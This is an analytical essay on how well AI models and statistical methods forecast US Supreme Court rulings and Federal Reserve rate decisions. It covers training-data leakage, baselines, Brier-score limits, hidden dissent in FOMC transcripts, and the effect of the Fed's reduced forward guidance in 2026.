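### Asking a general-purpose model

Training a model on past votes takes work, so most lawyers would ask a commercial chatbot instead. Haim and colleagues tested this approach on the 2023 term in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), using several models and a set of prompts. According to Stiglitz, the models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly below the FantasySCOTUS crowd's 83%. The best of them matched Stiglitz's specially trained model, though on a different term. All of these rulings came out by the summer of 2024, so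 they could have been in the training data of any model trained after that. A model that had memorized most of them would presumably have scored well above 82%, but partial memorization could still have helped.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) avoided most of this problem by testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. All four models came out before the term opened, so their original training data can't have included the rulings. The models forecast some parts of the decisions surprisingly well. But Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstate this ability, because much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case.

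Suppose a forecaster knows only that the Court has six conservatives and three liberals, and it predicts a 6–3 conservative victory in every case. It gets all nine votes right when the Court divides that way, and six of nine when the Court is unanimous for the conservative side. It does badly only when the liberal side wins. Over a term in which the conservatives win most of the contested cases, it could reach a fair vote-level accuracy without reading anything about the cases.

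Always predicting reversal is therefore too easy a baseline for individual votes. A better one would also account for which side each justice usually takes, and a model would have to beat that before anyone credited it with understanding briefs. Feldman's comparison for the 2025 term includes rules like this, such as ones based on standard scores of each justice's ideology and on counts of the words the justices directed at each side.

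Stillwell and Harrington's other main finding was that all four models forecast too many ideological splits. The error was worst in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds. Stiglitz's model, which was trained in a completely different way, had the same problem. Two of the unanimous affirmances it missed were *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, where the Court avoided a potentially political dispute by ruling on which court could hear it, and *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, an immigration case about whether courts could review the agency's decision at all. In the 2024 term, 23 of the 54 cases in Stiglitz's breakdown were unanimous, and a forecaster who expects a split whenever the subject is political will get many of those wrong.

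The reversal rate also changes between terms. Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reports that the justices found fault with appeals courts less often during the 2025 term than in the terms before. A model that tends to predict "reverse" when uncertain, as Stiglitz's does, would lose accuracy in such a term even if its ability to analyze cases hadn't changed. For the same reason, a score from the 2025 term can't be compared directly with one from 2024.

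### Forecasts recorded before the ruling

The most prominent live forecaster of the Court is SCOTUSbot, which The Economist has run since the summer of 2025. It draws on the briefs and oral arguments, according to the Irish magazine Village. The newspaper started with high-profile cases from the 2024 term. For the 2025 term, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open invited the public to compete with SCOTUSbot on several cases.

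SCOTUSbot's best-known forecast was that President Trump would lose 8–1 in his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reported the forecast before the ruling. He did lose, in *Trump v. Barbara*. But Feldman points out that a Washington Post analysis had already put the administration's chances as extremely low before the case was argued, so the result is little evidence that the program detected anything people had missed.

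Other successes have the same limitation. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, won a one-dollar bet when an AI system correctly drafted a 6–3 conservative ruling limiting nationwide injunctions, according to AlterNet's *'I told you so'*. A forecaster who knew only the names of the justices would expect that split. People are also more likely to tell a reporter about a forecast that came true. Headline cases are a poor sample too, because they are the most likely to follow ideological lines, where Stiglitz's model was already strong.

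Justice Sonia Sotomayor took the forecasts as a criticism of the Court. "It shows we're way too predictable," she told an audience in Alabama in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'* (2026). But to the extent that the forecasts' accuracy comes from the reversal rate, it reflects how the justices choose their cases more than how they think about them.

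A useful live record would give a probability for every case in a term. Stiglitz has been posting live forecasts for the 2025 term, in which the Court heard 59 cases (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*). The 2026 term opened in October and will probably not finish until about the end of June 2027. The full-term tests so far have used models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind the best now available. Newer models may read briefs much better, but a full term still provides fewer than 60 outcomes to test them on.

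### One case in detail: *Chatrie v. United States*

After a bank robbery, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the bank. The search began with every user within 150 meters during the half hour before and after the robbery. Google first handed over anonymous data. The officer then narrowed the list and asked for more, ending with names and contact details for three accounts, and didn't have to go back to a judge between these steps. One of the accounts belonged to Okello Chatrie, and a court later convicted him.

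Chatrie argued that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The lower courts' rulings were a poor guide to the law. Fourteen of the 15 judges on the federal appeals court voted against him, but they disagreed about why. Seven of the 15 thought there had been no search, because he had shared his location with Google, while another seven thought there had been one. The remaining judge voted against Chatrie without deciding whether there had been a search, because the officer had relied on the warrant in good faith.

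National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes an experiment that tested three legal AI products on the case after oral argument: CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, Harvey, and Protégé from LexisNexis. The article was published on June 17, before the Court ruled. Each product received the petition, each side's main brief, a volume of the case record and the argument transcript. The organizers used the same prompt to instruct each one to act as the justices, predict every vote with a short reason, and write the majority opinion. They ran each product once and did not reveal which product gave which answer.

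| Forecast | Outcome | Expected dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | Reverse, 5–4 | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett |
| Product 2 | Reverse, 5–4 | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett |
| Product 3 | Reverse, 7–2 | Thomas, Alito |

By contrast, the Associated Press reported from the argument, according to Feldman, that the Court seemed inclined to allow geofence warrants and had not embraced Chatrie's argument. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining his location records was a search. It sent the questions about the warrant back to the lower courts. Studies that sort rulings into "affirm" and "reverse" would normally count this as a reversal, so all three products were right about the outcome, though each was off by one vote on the size of the majority.

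This result is better than a lucky guess in some respects. The forecasts were on record before the ruling, so it can't have leaked into them. The products were told to use only the uploaded documents, and any press coverage that reached them anyway would have pushed them towards the wrong answer. Their forecasts also differed from the conclusions of 14 of the 15 appeals judges.

But always predicting reversal would also have been right. The three matching forecasts aren't three independent tests, since the products were given the same documents and prompt and may run on similar models. The organizers acknowledge that one case can't establish that a tool forecasts reliably. They asked each product to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, which is too coarse for a Brier score.

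The transcript contained more clues to the ruling than the press's reading of it suggests. *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, from Feldman's newsletter Legalytics, scores how closely the Court's opinions in 57 cases followed the issues and reasoning aired at argument. The average was 88.55 out of 100, and *Chatrie* scored 87.8, because the justices' questions about the privacy of location data reappeared in the opinion. However, the scorer had the finished opinion, which makes it much easier to find the decisive questions in a transcript.

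The products were least accurate about the grounds for the decision. They predicted that the Court would object that no judge had supervised the later steps of the search, and that it would require more oversight of such warrants. The Court decided only that there had been a search and left open whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie's conviction was likely to depend on that question, so even a correct forecast of "reverse" would not have shown whether he would stay in prison.

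## How much of the outcome is missing from the public record?

The three legal AI products that forecast *Chatrie* had the main briefs and the argument transcript, but all got the size of the majority wrong. A better model might have read the same documents more accurately. Or the documents may not have settled how every justice would vote, in which case no model could have been sure. The forecast ceiling is the best score any forecaster could reach using only the public record. If a model is already near the ceiling, a newer model won't help much.

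### Deriving the ceiling

Let Y be 1 if the Court reverses and 0 if it affirms. Let X be the public record and p(X) the true chance of reversal given that record. A forecaster who reads X and answers with the probability f can expect this Brier score:

Expected score = (f − p(X))² + p(X)(1 − p(X))

The first term measures how far the forecaster's answer is from the true chance, and a perfect reader of the record would bring it down to zero. The second term is the same for every forecaster, because someone who knows that the chance is 70% still doesn't know how this particular case will end. The ceiling on performance is therefore the average of the second term over all cases. Lower Brier scores are better, so a lower average means a higher ceiling.

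Now let Z be private information, such as a straw poll among the judges, and p(X, Z) the chance of reversal for someone who knows both. An outsider can't tell in advance which way Z would move the estimate, so p(X, Z) must average out to p(X). The outsider's uncertainty then splits into two parts:

p(X)(1 − p(X)) = average of p(X, Z)(1 − p(X, Z)) + variance of p(X, Z)

The average and the variance are both taken over the possible values of the private information Z, given the public record X. The first part is the uncertainty that remains for an insider who knows Z, and the second is how much knowing Z would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty on average. Private information that would not change the forecast does not help a forecaster, however closely the court or central bank guards it.

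Suppose the public record implies a 70% chance of reversal, but the judges have held a private straw poll. Someone who saw the result would put the chance at 95% two-thirds of the time and at 20% the rest of the time. These estimates must average to 70% when weighted by how often each occurs.

| | Outsider | Insider who saw the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected Brier score | 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 | ⅔ × 0.95 × 0.05 + ⅓ × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.085 |
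| Best expected accuracy | 70% | ⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 80% = 90% |

The difference between the two Brier scores, 0.125, is the variance of the insider's estimate: ⅔ × 0.25² + ⅓ × 0.50².

This kind of gap may not show up in accuracy. If the poll moved the chance of reversal only to 80% or 60%, with equal odds, the insider would still forecast "reverse" every time and be right 70% of the time. The Brier score would improve slightly, from 0.21 to 0.20.

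The formula is hard to apply because nobody observes p(X). Every case has its own briefs, so researchers can't count how often the same case ends in reversal. They can only use the scores of existing models to estimate the least that can be predicted. Stiglitz's model of the Supreme Court had a Brier score of 0.16 for cases, so, leaving luck aside, the best possible score at the end of oral argument is about 0.16 or lower, but researchers can't tell from this result how much lower.

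### What a forecaster may lack

Four different things can separate an outsider's forecast from the outcome.

| What is missing | FOMC, a week before the meeting | Supreme Court, just after oral argument | Could disclosure supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts | The staff forecast; what local businesses have told a regional president | Very little, since the briefs and the case record are public | Yes |
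| Private preferences | The rate that the chair intends to propose | The side that a justice already favors | Yes |
| Decisions not yet made | A governor who is torn between a hold and a cut | A justice whose vote will depend on what colleagues say in conference | No |
| Later events | An inflation report due before the vote | A new law that changes the dispute | No |

Of the information missing from the public record, only private facts and private preferences exist when the forecast is made, so only they could be disclosed then. In the straw-poll example, undecided judges and later events account for the 0.085 that remains for the insider.

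As a decision approaches, some uncertainty moves from one row of the table to another. Stiglitz describes a justice who is inclined to affirm, learns that a colleague wants to reverse, and changes sides to keep their bloc together. That vote does not exist on the day of the argument, but a week later it exists as a private preference. Knowing the conference vote could therefore improve a forecast made in the spring a good deal. For the FOMC, waiting mostly removes uncertainty about later events, because few economic reports can still arrive on the morning of the decision.

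### What oral argument adds

The justices' questions at oral argument are the part of the Supreme Court's deliberation that the public can hear. Stiglitz measured their value with an ablation, retraining a model without any information from the argument. The retrained model still had the briefs and the lower court's ruling, and it forecast the same 2024 term as the full model.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right (%) | Cases right (%) | Affirmances it found |
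|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 74 | 82 | 7 of 15 |
| Model without oral argument | 70 | 71 | 3 of 15 |
| "Reverse" every time | 65 | 73 | 0 of 15 |

Without the argument, the model predicted 40 of the 56 cases correctly, one fewer than it would have by always predicting reversal, the more common outcome. It still did better than that rule on individual votes. The loss in accuracy was concentrated in affirmances, because the model predicted reversal more often when it had less information. The share of votes to affirm that it predicted correctly fell from 61% to 30%.

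Stiglitz also warns that the value of argument depends on what one compares it with. In a study published in 2005, John Roberts looked at 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time. That doesn't show what the questions add, because a good reader of the briefs might have picked most of the same losers. The ablation is a better test, but it measures the effect of omitting one document on one model, which is not the same as the effect on the best accuracy any model could reach. A model stronger than Llama 3.1 might find in the briefs some of what Llama 3.1 found only in the questions, and the difference was only six cases.

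The gains differed a lot between justices. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and modestly for Roberts and Kagan. It hardly changed for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito, and for some it fell slightly. Ten points is only five or six votes, so the order within each group means little.

Without the oral argument, the model was right about Gorsuch around 55% of the time, no better than always guessing that he would reverse. Stiglitz suggests that Gorsuch's approach to the law is hard to infer from the basic features of a case, and that Sotomayor and Jackson may show their views more openly from the bench. The model could already predict those two about as well as the other justices without the argument. For Thomas and Alito, nearly all of the model's advantage over always guessing reversal came from documents written before the argument.

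There is much less evidence about the justices' private conference. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) cites a study of the Supreme Court in the late 1800s by Epstein, Segal and Spaeth. The dissent rate was 40% in the private conference votes and 9% in the published decisions, so many justices who lost the private vote evidently then joined the majority. Justices now dissent publicly much more often, so the gap is probably smaller. Any remaining gap affects accuracy on individual votes more than accuracy on case outcomes, because a model can predict a justice's view correctly and still get the published vote wrong.

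### Public documents against transcripts at the FOMC

The FOMC eventually releases its transcripts, so researchers can check what outsiders missed. Chernulich, Li and McGinn (2024), in *Does the Fed say it all?*, used the records of 357 meetings from 1982 to 2016 to examine whether a meeting's transcript predicts the next rate change better than its minutes and statement do.

They reduced each text to pairs of neighboring words and kept about 2,400 pairs strongly associated with rate increases or with cuts. They then selected among these pairs using LASSO, a statistical method that discards inputs that don't help. For each forecast, they estimated the model on the previous 100 meetings, using two sets of economic data. The basic set had inflation, growth and the last rate change. The broad set added surveys, a summary of 128 monthly series, and a score for the tone of FOMC statements.

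The table shows the root mean squared error of the forecast for the next meeting, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Text used | Basic economic data | Broad economic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.5 |
| Statements and minutes | 30.8 | 29.2 |
| Transcripts | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| All three | 29.0 | 28.1 |

With the basic data, the transcripts cut the forecast error by 2.5 basis points and the public documents cut it by 0.4. (The paper's text gives the transcripts' gain as around 5, which doesn't match its table.) With the broad data, the transcripts' gain shrank to 0.4 and the public documents made the forecast slightly worse. Chernulich and colleagues conclude that the Federal Reserve tells the public less than it could about its future decisions, and they consider their estimate of the gap conservative.

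That last judgment seems too generous. They appear to have chosen the word pairs using rate changes from the whole period, so the list may reflect decisions that the model then had to forecast. Transcripts are also far longer than minutes, so the selection had more chances to find pairs that fit by luck. None of these models forecasts well. Going by the public record of rate changes, always predicting "no change" would have had an error of little more than 20 basis points over the test years, well below every figure in the table. The transcripts probably contain information that the public documents lack, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help a competent forecaster.

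Every version of the model, with or without transcripts, made its largest errors around the rate increases of 1994 and early 1995, the recession of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. In 2001 and 2008 the Committee was responding to shocks that came after the meeting whose transcript the model had read. At those points the model mainly lacked information about later events, which no disclosure would have supplied.

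#### Do the minutes convey the tone of the meeting?

In *Algorithmic Examination of Monetary Policy Deliberations*, Aromí and Heymann combined two word lists with three language models to score how positive or negative the economic discussion was in the transcripts and minutes of 80 meetings from 2003 to 2012. The average transcript has about 50,000 words and the average set of minutes fewer than 6,000, yet the two tone scores had a correlation of 0.84. The tone of the minutes was also about as useful as that of the transcripts for predicting how private forecasters would revise their growth forecasts.

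The minutes seemed to lag behind changes in the tone of the discussion, typically missing about three tenths of the change from one meeting to the next. Early in the financial crisis, for instance, the transcripts were gloomier than the minutes. Part of this lag may be an artifact, because the transcript score appears on both sides of the equation that Aromí and Heymann estimated. Random error in that score would produce the same pattern even if the minutes were faithful.

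In *Synthetic surveys of monetary policymakers*, Aromí and Heymann checked the minutes by training 80 copies of a small language model, Llama 2, each on the transcript of one meeting. Each copy then completed every sentence in that meeting's minutes from its opening words. The completions were close in tone to the real minutes, and the researchers found no sign that the minutes were too optimistic during the worst of the crisis.

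Forecasters need more than the tone of a central bank's comments on the economy, because two meetings can sound equally worried while the members disagree about what to do. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024), a study that used GPT-4 to read FOMC documents from 1994 onwards, reports that the minutes closely reflect the transcripts. But it found more dissent in the transcripts than in the short statements released on the day of the decision.

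### Disagreement that does not reach the vote

Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker agreed with the interest rate that Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had proposed. Among voting members, 11.8% voiced disagreement, as did 19.3% of the presidents who had no vote that year. The official dissent rate was 7.5%. The first two figures are corrections. The original article gave 28% and 34%, and the abstract of *The FOMC* still puts the rate of disagreement at about 30%, so readers may come across a much larger gap than the data support.

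*Agree to Disagree* (Tsang and Yang, 2023) quotes Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, arguing at the Federal Open Market Committee's May 1998 meeting for some tightening because the economy was strong and financial markets were frothy. Others shared her concern, including Alfred Broaddus, who had no vote and said that if the Committee sat still, he hoped it would "at least sit uptight". The Committee left the rate at 5.5%, and Minehan voted for the decision despite her argument for tightening.

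The Committee's next move was a cut in September, followed by two more, after Russia's default in August had shaken financial markets. An outsider who had heard the members' discussion would probably have leaned towards predicting an increase later in the year, so knowing their private preferences would have made the forecast worse.

Tsang and Yang built a model to measure hidden dissent, meaning disagreement that the vote does not show, across 370 meetings from 1976 to 2018. It compares each member's remarks with the chair's and estimates the probability that the member voted no, which they use as the hidden dissent score. The model predicted 84% of votes correctly on transcripts outside its training data. About 93% of all votes were yes, so always guessing "yes" would usually be more accurate but would never identify a dissenter.

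A member who voted yes may have a high score because they disagreed but went along, or because the model misread their remarks. The vote is the same in both cases, so Tsang and Yang looked for other evidence. Hidden dissent was higher when inflation was rising and unemployment was low. It was also higher when members' anonymous interest rate projections were further apart, though those differences explained only about 12% of its variation. The score therefore measures something real but seems noisy.

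The model also detects objections that a hawkish or dovish label would not capture. Jerry Jordan of the Cleveland Fed dissented in favor of lower rates in 1992 and higher rates in 1994, and gave much the same reason both times: the Committee was not following a credible, systematic policy. The model scored him at 0.82 and 0.80. Of the 503 dissents from 1936 to September 2025, 62 were for neither a tighter nor an easier policy.

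#### Whose preference matters most

For *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023), research assistants read the transcripts of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990. The researchers then classified 4,772 contributions by which rate the participant wanted and why. According to a summary from the University of Texas at Austin, members proposed two, three or more different policies at many meetings.

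The final decision moved almost one for one with the chair's preference, and much less with anyone else's. Even large disagreements seldom led to a formal dissent, perhaps because members who dissented had less influence at later meetings. Every participant had read the staff forecast, but it explained little of the difference between their preferred rates.

This suggests that the most valuable private information for a forecaster is the rate the chair intends to propose. Greenspan's proposals, too, nearly always passed unchanged. But the chair doesn't necessarily dictate the result. Meade points out that Greenspan may have been good at anticipating what the group would accept. Either way, a reliable leak of the proposal would be nearly as good as the decision itself.

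This evidence on the chair all dates from 1997 or earlier, and the Committee of 2026 dissents more openly. At Jerome Powell's last meeting as chair, four members voted no. Only one, Stephen Miran, wanted a different rate that day, while the other three objected to a hint in the statement that rates might fall. EconReporter's *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* (2026) notes that a version of the hidden dissent score computed from the minutes was at times higher during the unanimous votes of 2022 to 2024. The number of dissenting votes is therefore a poor measure of how divided the Committee is.

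### Public information that few people use

Some of what forecasters miss may already be public. In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) used the hidden dissent score based on the minutes, which anyone can compute three weeks after a meeting. They added it to a model that forecasts US economic growth over the next four quarters from 123 public data series. Across 70 quarterly outcomes from 2008 to 2026, the score reduced the forecast error by 4.1%, and by 5.9% once the model also included financial conditions. Growth tended to be stronger than the public data implied when disagreement was high.

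They ran the same test with scores from the private transcripts, which cover 41 of those outcomes. The transcript scores made the growth forecast less accurate, while the score from the public minutes improved it by 3.8% over the same quarters. The staff forecast from the Tealbook improved the growth forecast by 6.5% over the 50 quarters available, but that gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

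Ortiz and Rodrigo infer that what the Committee chooses to write down about its disagreements matters more than what members say in the room. They may be right, but the transcripts could simply be noisier, since they contain a lot of talk unrelated to policy. The main result is also somewhat fragile. It vanished when they shrank the new score towards zero as strongly as the other data series, though they consider that too harsh for the variable under test. Another measure of disagreement drawn from the minutes did not reproduce the gain. And because the four-quarter periods overlap, the 70 outcomes carry only about as much information as 20 independent ones.

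The study forecasts growth and has only a modest bearing on rate decisions. High disagreement tended to precede higher interest rates over the following year, but it added no reliable information beyond what bond yields already implied. Ortiz and Rodrigo explicitly say they are not claiming to have found private information. If their result holds up, professional forecasters made errors that a closer reading of a public document would have reduced. Such errors belong in the first term of the expected-score formula, which measures the forecaster's own mistakes.

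### Why errors alone don't reveal private information

A model's Brier score is the sum of the error from its own mistakes and the error from uncertainty that the public record leaves. Researchers see only the sum, so they can't tell from a score of 0.16 whether a model predicted as well as the record allows or made poor use of a record that makes almost every decision predictable.

Looking at where a model's errors fall doesn't help much in estimating how much is missing from the public record, because different causes can produce the same wrong forecasts. Stiglitz's model did badly on criminal procedure, and Stiglitz considers several possible reasons, including judges' discretion. The model may also have seen too little material on the subject, or defendants who face prison may pursue weak and unusual claims that a company would settle. Unseen bargaining among the justices would also explain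 the errors.

Even a well-calibrated model's probabilities do not directly show the limit on how well decisions can be predicted. Stiglitz's case forecasts averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each probability had been exactly right, the expected Brier score would have been 0.65 × 0.35 − 0.15², or about 0.205. The actual score was 0.16, which is lower and therefore better, and the model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. So it was either underconfident or lucky that term, and its probabilities overstated how uncertain the cases were.

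When a forecaster using only public information outperforms a model, that is firmer evidence that some of the model's errors don't come from gaps in the public record. The FantasySCOTUS crowd, for example, predicted the justices' votes in the 2024 term better than the model did, without access to the justices' private conference. Market prices are less useful for this comparison because insiders may be trading.

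Records released later allow a more direct test. A researcher would have the same forecaster predict decisions whose private documents are now open, once from the public record alone and once with the private documents added. The average improvement in the Brier score estimates the variance term in the formula, at least for that forecaster. The added documents must stop before the vote. An FOMC transcript, for example, would have to end before the chair makes a proposal. A control run should add a similar amount of irrelevant text, since extra text alone can change a model's answers. Ortiz and Rodrigo ran a comparable check and found that the length of the minutes alone did not improve their forecasts.

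Leakage is a problem here too, because any new model's training data will probably include the decision by the time the Federal Reserve releases the transcript. To avoid this, a researcher could now save an open-weight model whose training ended before January 2026, along with its forecast for that month's meeting. Around 2031, the researcher could give the Tealbook and the first part of the transcript to the same model, whose training data could not include the outcome.

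Even then, a small improvement would be hard to interpret. *Op-Fed*, which labels transcript sentences, estimates that fewer than 8% of all sentences in the transcripts lean towards tighter or looser policy. The rest are about the economy, the wording of announcements and other matters. A model given the private record could still miss the few remarks that decided the vote.

The Supreme Court has no schedule for releasing its internal records. Scholars have worked from the private papers of former justices, which tend to become available decades after the decisions, so a similar test on the 2025 term may have to wait as long.

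## What happens to forecasts when an institution changes what it publishes?

Central banks and courts choose much of what goes into their public record, so they can raise or lower the limit on forecast accuracy by publishing more or less. The FOMC words its statement partly to shape what investors expect, so when a model forecasts the next decision well from that statement, some of its accuracy comes from the Committee's effort to signal the decision in advance. In 2026 the Committee began to publish less, which gives researchers an imperfect natural experiment.

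### Predictable on purpose

The FOMC directly controls only a very short-term interest rate. Rates on mortgages and company loans depend more on what investors expect that rate to be over the next several years, and forward guidance changes those expectations. If the Committee hints at a cut, investors buy bonds, and longer-term rates fall before the cut happens. By the day of the meeting, market prices already include the cut, and the Committee has a reason to go through with it, because leaving the rate unchanged would jolt the markets. Guidance therefore makes a decision easier to forecast both by disclosing what the members intend and by making them less willing to change their minds.

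A single word can hint at the next decision. In its June 2025 statement, the Federal Reserve (2025) mentioned "the extent and timing of additional adjustments" to its rate. The latest adjustments had been cuts, so "additional" suggested another cut. A model can learn that cue without learning anything about how the members weigh inflation against jobs.

Suppose a hint from the Committee lets any careful reader make a well-calibrated 95% forecast of its decision. The best expected Brier score is then 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If the Committee drops the hint and the economic data alone support only a 70% forecast, the best expected score worsens to 0.21. The forecaster's skill hasn't changed, so a score from years of heavy guidance is a poor predictor of scores in years with less guidance.

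Guidance can also mislead. The Committee's hint of a rate cut drew three dissents in April 2026, but its next move, in September, was an increase. A hint reflects what the Committee intends given what it knows at the time, and inflation then stayed higher than most members had hoped.

### The statement shrinks

Kevin Warsh became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) issued its first statement under him on June 17. Its seven sentences give the decision, describe the economy, and end with a promise: "The Committee will deliver price stability." None is about the next rate decision. Rugaber (2026), in *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged*, called the statement unusually short.

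Other participants shared Warsh's view. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16–17, 2026* (2026), a majority saw advantages in a shorter statement, and most preferred not to repeat the hint of a rate cut. The committee voted 12–0, compared with 8–4 in April.

The only change in the prose from the June statement to the July one was that the Committee "is continuing" its policy on bank reserves, where in June it had "reaffirmed" it. Any stance score based on the wording would be practically the same for both months. But the vote went from 12–0 to 9–3, and all three dissenters wanted an increase. The vote count at the top of the July statement was its best clue to the increase that followed seven weeks later.

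A short statement also makes stance scores cruder, because relabeling one sentence out of seven from neutral to hawkish moves the simplest score by 0.14. Another problem is that a classifier's training data, if drawn from older statements, may include nothing quite like the promise about price stability. Investors evidently took the promise as a sign of resolve. Market measures of expected near-term inflation fell after the June meeting, and the investors the Federal Reserve consulted attributed this partly to the statement and press conference, but the Fed's own staff thought the fall was mostly technical.

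The Committee still gives some signals about its future decisions. In June it published its members' rate projections, which showed nearly half of them open to an increase later in the year. In August, at the Jackson Hole central banking conference, Warsh described a test for action, which was whether the Committee was confident that underlying inflation was moving to its goal clearly and fast enough. In September he announced an increase, saying that inflation had failed this test. He called the approach a commitment to "a monetary policy discipline, not to a decision", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

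This is still guidance, but it is harder to use. Forecasters could once just look for the word "additional", but now they have to judge the inflation figures as the Committee would. A strong language model may judge them better than a word list, but there have been too few decisions so far to test this.

### The arguments over saying less

Rugaber reported that Warsh and many economists think financial markets now depend too much on the Federal Reserve's guidance, and that guidance works best in a crisis or a downturn. According to *美联储重磅改革落地* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, Warsh has also complained that guidance constrains policymakers when they have to decide. The same report says questions at the press conference now last about half an hour, down from about 45 minutes. Byun and colleagues found that the press conference was the text most closely related to rates a year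 or so later, so the shorter session may make long-horizon forecasts less accurate.

If investors mostly repeat what the Committee has told them, the Committee learns little from market prices. Those prices also give an outside forecaster less independent evidence than they seem to.

Critics expect larger surprises. George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, told Rugaber that guidance has held down volatility and borrowing costs, but he thought losing it would have a modest effect, raising mortgage rates by perhaps a quarter of a point. *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), Raw Story's summary of a New York Times report, cites former vice chair Donald Kohn, who argued that markets cannot adjust in advance to worries that the Federal Reserve never voices. Clearer signals could therefore help it avoid unusually large moves and emergency meetings.

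### Were the decisions harder to foresee?

The table compares what investors expected shortly before each of Warsh's first four meetings with what the Committee did. The first three expectations come from the minutes. The last is the odds traders gave two weeks before the meeting, evidently for a rate increase, from *Traders Give Warsh A 42% Chance Of Doing Something This Month* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

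| Meeting, 2026 | What investors expected | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 16–17 | No change | No change, 12–0 |
| July 28–29 | About a one-in-three chance of an increase | No change, 9–3 |
| September 15–16 | High odds of a quarter-point increase | Quarter-point increase, 12–0 |
| October 27–28 | A 42% chance of an increase | No change, with dissents |

Investors favored the correct outcome all four times, while always predicting "no change" would have been right three times. The large surprises that critics predicted have not happened so far. But investors were far from certain in July and probably in October. Their forecasts for those two meetings have Brier scores of 0.11 and 0.18, compared with nearly 0 for a forecaster who was sure of a hold.

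The shorter statement explains at most part of that doubt. Inflation was around 4%, oil prices were swinging with the conflict in the Middle East, and the Committee was close to changing direction, so investors would have been unsure under any chair. The record of Kazinnik and Sinclair's live simulation covers too few of these meetings to separate the effect of the shorter statement from these other causes.

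Forecasts further ahead were already poor before the change. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in its April minutes that the typical respondent to its survey of market expectations expected two rate cuts over the next year. By July, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026), the median respondent expected no change in 2026 or 2027. Market prices then fully reflected an increase by September, which did happen. The two measures differ partly because the April survey figure uses each respondent's single most likely path, while prices average over many paths and include a payment for risk. The survey missed the increase both with guidance and without it.

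There is also little evidence on volatility. Measures of interest rate volatility were largely unchanged between the June and July meetings. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) record that volatility rose moderately for longer-term rates before the September meeting. They attribute investors' shift towards expecting an increase partly to inflation data and partly to the Committee's communications.

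A better test would compare the FOMC with another central bank. The European Central Bank faced the same oil shock and also raised rates in 2026. If markets became worse at forecasting the FOMC but not the ECB, and the ECB had not changed its own style of communication, the FOMC's new style would be a more convincing explanation. Researchers would still need data from several years of meetings.

### Fewer decisions to forecast

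Those meetings will become less frequent. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces its tentative meeting schedule for 2027* (2025) listed eight regular meetings, each with a policy statement. The revised calendar of November 2026 has seven rate decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026). The Committee will spend the October meeting on long-term strategy, without a vote or a statement, and has moved the year's last decision from December to November 16–17. Warsh expects six rate decisions in 2028.

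Warsh argues that policymakers need more new information between decisions and more time for large questions. The existing calendar does have awkward dates, such as the meeting of December 8–9, 2026, which ends a day before the November price figures come out. But William English, a former director of monetary affairs at the Federal Reserve, told the Times, "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter." After the September 2027 decision, the next two will follow at intervals of nine and ten weeks, compared with six or seven on the old calendar.

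The clearest effect for forecasters is a smaller sample, since five years of live forecasts would give 30 outcomes with six meetings a year, down from 40 with eight. The "no change" baseline may also become less accurate. Between January 2016 and April 2025, the Committee changed its rate at about 27 of roughly 75 meetings, so it held at 64% of them. With six meetings a year, it would have met about 56 times, and if it had still made each change separately, it would have held at only 52% of meetings. If it had combined some changes, the moves would have been larger and their size harder to predict. Accuracy scores from before and after 2027 will therefore need different baselines.

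### What courts can withhold

Courts control some of the data that models need, and Stiglitz proposes that they use this control to keep their decisions moderately predictable, by adjusting three practices. Stiglitz thinks that some predictability helps people obey the law and settle disputes, but that too much would leave courts with few chances to reconsider the law.

The mildest is the date on which a court names the judges in a case. US federal appeals courts usually assign each case to a panel of three judges from a larger bench, and the choice of judges is one of the best predictors of the result. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. names the panel about two months before oral argument. Many others do it one or two weeks before, and the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the argument. (Most of these details come from a 2011 survey, so some courts may have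 changed their practice.)

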